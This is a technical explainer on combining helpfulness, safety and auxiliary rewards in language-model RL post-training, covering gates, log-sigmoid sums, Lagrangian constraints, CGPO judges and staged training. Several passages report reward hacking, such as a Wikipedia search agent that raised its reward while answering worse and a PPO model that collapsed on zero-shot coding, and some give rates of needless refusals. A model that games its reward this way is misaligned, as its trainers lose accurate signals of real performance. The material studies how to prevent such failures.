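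The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, while the gains on other prompts were small. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3. Much of the gain on malicious prompts may therefore come from the model learning to write the kind of refusal that its training rewarded.

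In a more independent test, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
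| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is good evidence that the whole safe-completion method made answers more useful without making them less safe. It doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed, because the fine-tuning examples also changed and neither model was trained on a sum of the same two scores. Although safety improved overall, the safe-completion model's automatically graded safety was slightly lower on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

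The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different training data and greater general ability, any of which could have helped. These differences could also explain the most striking result, from 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the answers that the grader marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Across the full set of prompts, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were also less severe, so the method probably explains some of GPT-5's improvement.

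A graded safety score could produce this pattern. If a response scores 1.0 with no violation, 0.6 with a minor one and 0 with a severe one, training encourages the policy to leave out the most dangerous details even if the response still breaks the safety rules. These results are for GPT-5, and OpenAI may train its later models differently.

### A product around a sum

Developers can also multiply a whole weighted sum by scores for basic requirements. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the report on a Cantonese reasoning model, uses this reward:

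$$R = m_{\text{lang}}\; g_{\text{fmt}}\,\big(0.5\, r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, \bar r_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

The format gate $g_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output begins with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier $m_{\text{lang}}$ ranges from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward for text in the wrong language or script. The last term averages three scores, which measure signs of step-by-step reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. If the task score is 1, the average is 0.6 and the language multiplier is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.40.

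The gate also rejects reasoning blocks that contain only a placeholder such as "none", "null" or "no reasoning". The developers added this list to fix a defect they had measured. A block containing the word "none" isn't empty, so it would pass a check that rejects only empty blocks.

The gate enforces the format but not correctness. A wrong answer with the right format, language, length and signs of reasoning still gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a correct answer whose other three scores are zero. Developers who want correctness to take priority have to include it in the gate.

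### Adding log-sigmoids

The safe-completion formula needs scores between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores have no fixed range or zero point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, convert each score into a probability by comparing it with a reference value. Their combined reward is

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

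Here $r_i$ is the response's score on criterion $i$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt that is good enough on that criterion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on every criterion.

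The logarithm follows from the KL penalty. Under this penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, the multiplier is that probability. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy then gives each response the probability it would have under the starting model, given that the response is good.

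An example from the paper shows how this differs from adding raw scores:

| Response | Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | Chance of beating the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw scores above the references | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Unbalanced | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

Training on the raw sum favors neither response. Training on the log-sigmoid sum raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8.

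The log-sigmoid also shrinks the differences between very high scores. If one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%, training on the raw score increases the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so training on the raw score gives its errors a large effect.

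This version also avoids the vanishing incentive in the safe-completion product. The slope for safety doesn't depend on helpfulness, so making a useless answer safer still raises the reward. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 when the score is 3 points above it. However, the reward has no lower limit, so one very bad score can outweigh all the others.

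The reference values act as weights, since a low reference is easy to beat and training soon shifts to the other criteria. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, where a refusal would be too easy to beat, they used the 85th percentile of scores, estimated from 64 answers by the starting model. When they combined the two criteria in reinforcement learning, they used the 75th percentile for helpfulness. *Reward Model Aggregation*, an earlier workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, also stressed the choice of reference.

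A separate test on helpfulness showed that the reference has to vary with the prompt, since the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw score. A reward model's zero point can differ between sets of prompts, so a fixed reference may be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing.

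Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum on a small PaLM 2 model from Google, with helpfulness and harmlessness reward models of 220 million parameters. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum gave more wins at every distance from the starting model. Its advantage was greatest at large distances, where the policy trained on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models.

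The researchers also sampled up to 191 answers from the untrained policy and picked the one with the highest combined reward. The log-sigmoid sum did better here too, which suggests that it ranks answers better as well as being harder to exploit. But an answer counted as a success only if it was good on both criteria, which is what the formula is designed to favor. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

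The formula is also inaccurate when the scorers aren't independent. If two scorers measure almost the same quality, a response with a 50% chance of passing each one has about a 50% chance of passing both, but the formula gives 25%. Adding overlapping scorers therefore increases the weight of the quality they share. Taking the lowest score would avoid this double counting but cause other problems, which are covered in the section on reward hacking that comes from the combination.

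### The conditional-reward formula

A conditional reward treats its components unequally. It always pays the primary reward $r_p$, and pays the auxiliary rewards $a_k$ only when the primary reward has reached a threshold $t$:

$$R = r_p + g(r_p)\sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad g(r_p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_p \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns another:

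| Answer | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity are simply added, a short wrong answer gets the same score as a long correct one. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers removes this tie, and doing so improved accuracy in NVIDIA's GDPO experiments.

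If the primary reward has many possible values, a strict threshold may be too abrupt. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer design from earlier work. An auxiliary score counts in full if the primary score is at least 0.5, and otherwise is capped at the primary score. For example, a program that passes 30% of its tests and has a length score of 0.9 gets 0.3 for length. The sum of the two scores still jumps at the threshold. With the same length score, a program that passes 49% of its tests earns 0.98, and one that passes 50% earns 1.40.

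### A search agent that earned more by answering worse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of why such conditions matter. The project it describes trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Four other terms rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

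At first, the reward was the sum of all five terms. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the score for supported answers to about 88%. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model had learned to look like a careful researcher, which was easier than finding the right answer. At step 1,302, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

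The new reward made the other four terms depend on F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot a$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the other terms, with penalties counted as negative. The multiplier $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer can no longer earn reward by citing its sources well. Because the multiplier rises smoothly, a partly right answer still earns a little for good behaviour. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

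The formula also reduces the penalties for bad answers. A completely wrong answer gets no penalty for repeating the same search 20 times. If the penalties exceeded the reward for supported answers by more than 1.37 points, a perfect answer would get a negative reward, which is lower than the 0 for a completely wrong one. A developer using this formula should keep the penalties small or apply some of them to every answer.

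Later tests show that the gate helped but was not the only thing that kept training stable. A run without it performed worse and declined but did not collapse, which makes it harder to attribute the first collapse entirely to the plain sum. A run that rewarded F1 alone collapsed and made many unnecessary searches. Replacing the gate with a constant multiplier gave the worst result among the variations in reward structure.

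The numbers are also uncertain. Verma initially chose between versions of the model using only about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points. Two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave the best version average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book doesn't resolve the difference. The book usefully describes how the failure developed, but it doesn't establish how much a gate would improve another model.

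### Gates that stay closed

The policy learns nothing about secondary goals from a gated reward if almost no answer passes the gate. Suppose the primary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every other reward depends on it. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 16 responses will contain no correct answer 19% of the time, and at a success rate of 1% this rises to 85%. Every reward in such a group is zero, so GRPO makes no update, even if some of the wrong answers were much closer than others.

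Verma warns that too strict a gate can recreate the problem of having no reward signal at the start of training. To avoid this, Verma suggests fine-tuning on good examples first, giving credit for partly correct answers, or starting with easier tasks. The search agent could use a gate because F1 gave partial credit from the beginning.

For longer tasks, such as filling in and submitting an online form, Verma recommends separating the rewards by when they should apply:

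| Reward or penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Valid tool calls, forbidden actions, repeated actions | Always |
| Progress on the task | When a check confirms that the page has really changed, for example that a field contains the correct value |
| Efficiency and quality of the route taken | Only after confirmed progress or success |

An agent that earns a point whenever it fills in a field can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Checking that the value is correct makes this harder. The easiest way for an agent to use few steps is to give up early, and delaying the efficiency reward avoids encouraging this.

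The same book advises giving format rewards in maths only when the answer is correct, but always applying them when an agent uses tools. This is reasonable because a malformed tool call prevents the agent from doing anything, whereas a well-formatted wrong answer has no value. *CantoneseLLM v2* does the reverse and gives a correct answer no reward if its format is wrong, which works only if the policy already gets the format right fairly often.

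### When every answer passes

A gate also stops working as intended once the task becomes easy. If all the responses in a group are correct, they all get the same primary reward, and the auxiliary rewards alone determine which responses training favours. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, then scales up even tiny differences in the auxiliary rewards.

Leng and colleagues give an example with eight responses, a reward for correctness and a length reward that depends on correctness. If all eight are correct and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 before the final normalisation across the batch. If four responses are correct with full length scores and the other four are wrong, each wrong response gets −1.87. A correct answer that is very slightly too long therefore receives a larger penalty than a wrong answer in the other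 group.

To measure the effect, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on maths, code, instruction following and writing at once. Late in training, 16% of the maths groups that contributed to an update contained only correct responses. Removing the auxiliary rewards that depended on a primary score raised the final maths score by 7.9 points and also improved code, but it lowered the writing score by 5.3 points, so removing them everywhere was not a solution.

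The CONCUR method changes the normalised auxiliary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions. If one response in a group has a higher primary score than another, its auxiliary score can't be lower, and responses with a perfect primary score must all have the same auxiliary score. Across three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, CONCUR gave higher average results than seven other methods of calculating advantages, and than training without the auxiliary rewards.

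Because of the second condition, when maths answers are scored only as right or wrong, CONCUR ignores differences in length among correct answers in the same group. The length reward then only increases the advantage of correct answers over wrong ones, and no longer trains the policy to prefer a short correct solution to a long one. An adaptive version can relax the condition when the primary score has more than two values and the auxiliary reward tends to agree with it, but it behaves the same way on right-or-wrong maths problems. A developer who added the length reward to get shorter solutions to such problems would need another method.

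## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable penalty

With a constraint, developers set a limit on harm before training, and the training software adjusts the weight on safety until the model meets that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this technique to language models from an older branch of reinforcement learning. When developers add, switch or multiply scores instead, they choose a formula and find out only after training how often the model gives harmful answers.

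### How the penalty rises and falls

The aim is to make the average helpfulness reward $R$ as high as possible while keeping the average cost $C$, a score that rises with harm, at or below a limit $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

The Lagrangian method, a standard way of solving problems with limits, turns this into a single expression:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - b\big)$$

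The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each point of cost. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy trains on $R - \lambda C$, which is an ordinary weighted sum. The training algorithm then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers $\lambda$ if the average is below it.

The bank robbery example from the first section shows why the penalty has to move in both directions. If each answer's cost is its harmlessness score with the sign reversed, the combined rewards are:

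| Answer | Helpfulness | Cost | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable plan | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | −9 |
| Bare refusal | −2 | −3 | −1.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Thoughtful explanation | 1 | −2 | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |

The explanation comes first for any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 3. Below that range the plan wins, and above it the bare refusal does.

Dai and colleagues update the penalty with this rule:

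$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, e^{\alpha \lambda (\bar C - b)}$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the penalty changes. In their last round of training, $\alpha$ was 0.04, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the limit was −3. The table uses those settings with invented average costs:

| Update | Average cost | Distance above the limit | λ before | λ after |
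|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 6 | −5 | −2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

In the first update the exponent is 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and $e^{0.2}$ is 1.22. The penalty keeps rising in the next two updates even though the policy is getting safer, because the cost is still above the limit. It holds steady when the cost reaches the limit and falls once the cost drops below it.

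Since $\lambda$ also appears in the exponent, a small penalty changes slowly. When the cost is 5 points above the limit, a $\lambda$ of 1 rises by 22% in one update, but a $\lambda$ of 0.1 rises by only 2%. After a long safe period, the penalty could therefore respond slowly if harmful answers returned. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the more common rule, which adds a multiple of the excess to $\lambda$ and replaces any negative result with zero. The paper also gives each limit its own multiplier, so a developer can set separate limits on, say, toxicity and privacy violations.

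### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost while still giving some harmful answers. Suppose safe answers have a cost of −4, harmful ones have a cost of 10, and the average must be at most −3. Out of 100 answers, 7 can be harmful, because the average is then −3.02. If the safe answers become safer, with a cost of −5, the policy can give 13 harmful answers and still meet the limit. Extra caution on harmless questions can therefore allow more harmful answers elsewhere.

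Neither a gate on each response nor the product reward that OpenAI used for safe completions allows this, since one response's safety score has no effect on another's reward. A developer could also count each harmful response as 1 and each harmless response as 0, which would make the average the share of harmful responses. But training would then not reward the policy for making a harmful response less harmful unless the response became harmless enough to count as 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limits on the average by arguing that a strict limit on every response would make training brittle and dependent on the worst case.

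### Safe RLHF

These limits are meaningful only if the cost has a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues got one from the way they collected their data. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

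Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, which tie its score to a probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

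A cost of 0 means the model predicts a 50% chance that an answer is unsafe, and a cost of −3 means it predicts a 4.7% chance. Without the labels, the software could not determine whether the policy had met the limit, and the method would reduce to a sum with a fixed weight.

The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and ran the whole procedure three times. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts it handled badly. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 for the other two.

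By the end, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model's Elo score, calculated from human judges' head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than the original model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with these leads would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

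The adjustable penalty doesn't account for all of this improvement. Each round also brought new prompts, new labels and new scorers, and a model that answers harmfully more than half the time has a lot of room to improve. The limit was also only as reliable as the cost model, which classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two.

A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of adjusting the penalty. Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare them with Alpaca-7B. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

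In theory, some fixed weight should do as well. If the policy could take any form, the best policy within the limit would also be the best policy for one particular value of $\lambda$, given the same KL penalty. Adjusting $\lambda$ would then mainly avoid the need to find that value by trial. The researchers tested nothing between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a better fixed weight. But the best weight may also change as the policy becomes safer, which could explain some of the difference.

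### Stopping a reward before it misleads

Developers can also use a limit to stop the policy from pushing a useful reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched what a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged the results by an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, rather than by human ratings.

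When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose at first and then fell while the reward continued to rise. They call the reward level at which the score starts to fall the proxy point. When the two rewards were combined, their best levels differed from their separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. Training towards the joint levels gave better results.

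Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward $r_i$ at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

Because each reward has to equal its target, its multiplier can be positive or negative. If the target is 0.50 and the policy scores 0.40, the multiplier rises and training pushes the reward up. If the policy scores 0.60, the multiplier falls, and if it turns negative, training pushes the reward back down. A weighted sum with positive weights would keep favoring higher scores even above the target.

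This method scored better in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights when both methods had ten preliminary runs to find their settings. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. However, it needed accurate targets. Setting them 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and setting them 10% higher pushed the policy past the useful range.

To find the targets, the developer must repeatedly evaluate the model on the measure they actually care about. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, but tested it with only two rewards and a fairly small range of workable targets. The search would be much more expensive with human ratings instead of automatic measures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model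 built from a language model, and located the proxy point using a second "gold" model instead of people.

The approach doesn't always transfer to other rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Lagrangian rule to maths training, where it collapsed in all four settings. The section on reward hacking that comes from the combination covers this result.

### Meta's mixture of judges

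*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, proposes a constrained method without an adjustable penalty, partly because such penalties need a lot of tuning. The method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into five tasks and chooses a reward model, judges and training settings for each. General chat, instruction following, and maths and coding share a helpfulness reward model. A second reward model predicts whether users will like an answer, and a third scores safety on prompts with harmful intent.

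The judges check for faults that the reward models tend to miss, and each returns only a pass or a fail. They include programs that check maths answers, run unit tests and verify that countable instructions were followed, as well as language models that look for false claims, needless refusals and unsafe content. The researchers call the collection a mixture of judges.

In the main version of CGPO, the reward depends on a comparison with a baseline answer to the same prompt:

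$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma(r - r_{\text{base}}) & \text{if the response passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the estimated probability that the response is better than the baseline. Suppose a batch has four responses with estimates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the last one fails a judge. The judge acts as a gate on each response, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.475. Subtracting the mean gives +0.325, +0.125, +0.025 and −0.475, so training makes the response that the reward model scored highest less likely. The reward also has a factor that falls as a response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, and reaches zero at a set distance.

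Xu and colleagues also tested two other ways of using the judges. CRRAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best response that passes every judge and ignores the failures. CODPO forms a pair from the best response that passes and the worst one that fails, and trains on it with a version of DPO. The researchers compared all three with ordinary DPO and PPO, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and using mostly open data:

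| Measure | DPO | PPO | CGPO, main version | CGPO, CRRAFT | CGPO, CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 win rate | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 18.3% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 16.8% |
| MATH accuracy | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples in the prompt | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
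| Unsafe answers | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Needless refusals | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.4% over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, but this doesn't match the paper's results. The main version gained 1.1 percentage points, CRRAFT gained 18.4, and CODPO lost 6.7. The reported 12.5% gain on Arena-Hard does match CRRAFT's result.

The model trained with PPO failed almost every problem on HumanEval, a coding test, when the prompt contained no examples. With four worked examples, it solved 66% of them, so it could still program. It had probably learned a way of answering that earned a high reward but failed the test without examples to follow. When Xu and colleagues removed all the judges from CGPO's main version, its coding score without examples also began to fall sharply after about 180 training steps. Since nothing else changed, this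 is good evidence that the judges had prevented the failure.

The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence that the judges help, because the PPO run used a single reward model trained on all the data, while CGPO used three reward models and different settings for each task. CGPO combines the updates from its five tasks with fixed weights, so developers still have to decide how much each task should count.

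The gate didn't guarantee safety either. In the main version, 5% of answers to hostile prompts were unsafe, compared with 3% under PPO, but the rate of needless refusals was 4%, compared with 12% under PPO. CODPO had the fewest unsafe answers and the most needless refusals. The versions used the same judges and reward models but differed in how they traded off the two errors.

### Whether the final model meets the limit

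A large developer has tested CGPO's constraints on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a research experiment and without an adjustable penalty. Research on constraints with adjustable penalties has mostly turned to theoretical guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for having only experimental support.

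One difficulty is that the policy and the penalty can keep chasing each other. If the average cost swings between −1 and −5, its mean over training is −3, which meets a limit of −3. But developers release the last policy, which might be the one at −1. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged that the usual theory covers only averages over training, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds that averaging the parameters of a large model is not possible. It proposes a fixed $\lambda$ with a penalty that applies only above the limit:

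$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - b,\; 0\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the average cost is 1 point below the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian adds 1.5 to the objective, which encourages the policy to become even safer, while this version adds nothing. According to the paper, a suitable fixed $\lambda$ keeps any violation within a small bound. The developer again has to choose $\lambda$, but it only needs to be large enough to enforce the limit, whereas the weight in a sum has to balance the objectives correctly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* keeps the adjustable penalty and offers a proof that a modified update makes the last policy converge.

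A more practical safeguard is to test the model after training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) first train with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost, then check the finished model with a statistical test that allows for sampling error. For example, a model with a measured average cost of −3.1 and a margin of error of 0.3 might really average −2.8, so it should fail if the limit is −3. They tried the method on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

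Other researchers want the limit to hold during training as well. Some methods use no reward models and instead ask people to compare answers from slightly altered copies of the policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these copies may break the limit even if the final policy does not, and proposes a method that keeps every copy within the limit with high probability.

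The limit can be on helpfulness instead of harm. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety while setting a minimum for helpfulness, in an experiment where the policy chooses between two existing answers. Before training, average helpfulness was 0.239 below the minimum. After training, it was 0.0006 below the minimum on the training data and above it on the test data, and the safety score had also improved. The scores come from learned reward models, so the experiment shows that the method can meet a numerical limit, but not that people would find the answers safer or more helpful.

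Developers can also apply the penalty without training the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate $\lambda$ from a small set of example prompts and then use $R - \lambda C$ to choose among several answers from the model. When they use the same score to steer the model token by token, the method no longer guarantees that the model meets the limit.

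## Keeping rewards apart: training stages and specialist models

The methods so far combine several scores into one reward for one model. Developers can instead apply the rewards in successive training stages, or train separate copies of the model on separate rewards and merge the copies. Either way, they don't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a passed test is worth.

### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

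DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, mostly on rule-based rewards and brought in reward models only near the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this sequence:

| Step | Training data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | None |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Reasoning problems | Rules and a language term |
| Second fine-tuning | Reasoning and general examples | None |
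| Second reinforcement learning stage, first 1,300 steps | Reasoning problems | Rules and a language term |
| Second reinforcement learning stage, last 400 steps | Reasoning problems and general prompts | The same, plus preference reward models |

The second fine-tuning starts again from the base model, so what the policy learned in the first reinforcement learning stage carries over only through the answers it wrote for the fine-tuning data.

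DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for maths, code and logic because it had found that models learn to hack them during long training runs, and retraining them takes more compute. The rules check whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning sits inside the required tags, and the two checks have equal weight. The language term is the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek added it because an earlier model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores.

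Each general prompt comes from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, which determines which reward model scores the response. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each. It evaluates only the final summary that the user sees, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Failed attempts in the reasoning therefore don't lower the score if the summary is useful. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, and it evaluates the reasoning as well as the summary. It can still penalise a response that works out how to make a bomb and then refuses in the summary. OpenAI's safe-completion scorers, by contrast, evaluate only the final response.

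DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 of the 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In a run DeepSeek documented, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The limit gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors, though it doesn't correct them. The KL penalty probably offered little protection, because its coefficient in the first stage was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings.

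### Why DeepSeek merged the stages

By December 2025, DeepSeek had moved reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says this was to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task destroys what the model learned from an earlier one. If maths problems stay in the mix, an update that makes the model worse at maths soon lowers its reward.

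The merged stage ran for thousands of steps, while R1 trained with preference rewards for only 400. The longer run may have been possible because DeepSeek replaced R1's reward models for general tasks with a generative reward model, which judges each response against a rubric written for its prompt. Reasoning and agent tasks still used rule-based rewards, with a length penalty and the language term.

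Merging the stages brings back the problem of scale, because V3.2's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Some settings also suit one domain better than another. DeepSeek found that maths did well with a weak KL penalty or none, while other domains needed a stronger one.

V3.2 still kept some separation. Before the merged stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, including maths, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for the final model. A model fine-tuned on that data performed almost as well as the specialists, and the merged stage eliminated the remaining difference.

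### The case for one domain at a time

NVIDIA instead trains its Nemotron-Cascade models on one domain after another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When fine-tuning moves to a new dataset, the model stops training on the old examples, and every update pulls it towards exact new targets. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own responses and the reward doesn't require particular wording, so a policy that learned to check its arithmetic during maths training can keep doing so during code training.

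The argument fails when two stages reward opposite behaviour on similar prompts. If one stage rewards detailed, step-by-step answers and the next rewards short ones, the second will undo the first. NVIDIA therefore keeps the overlap between the stages' prompts small. It also runs general stages, such as preference training, before maths and code, so that general habits don't overwrite the specialised skills. DeepSeek used the reverse order for R1, presumably because it trusted its preference rewards only for a short period of training.

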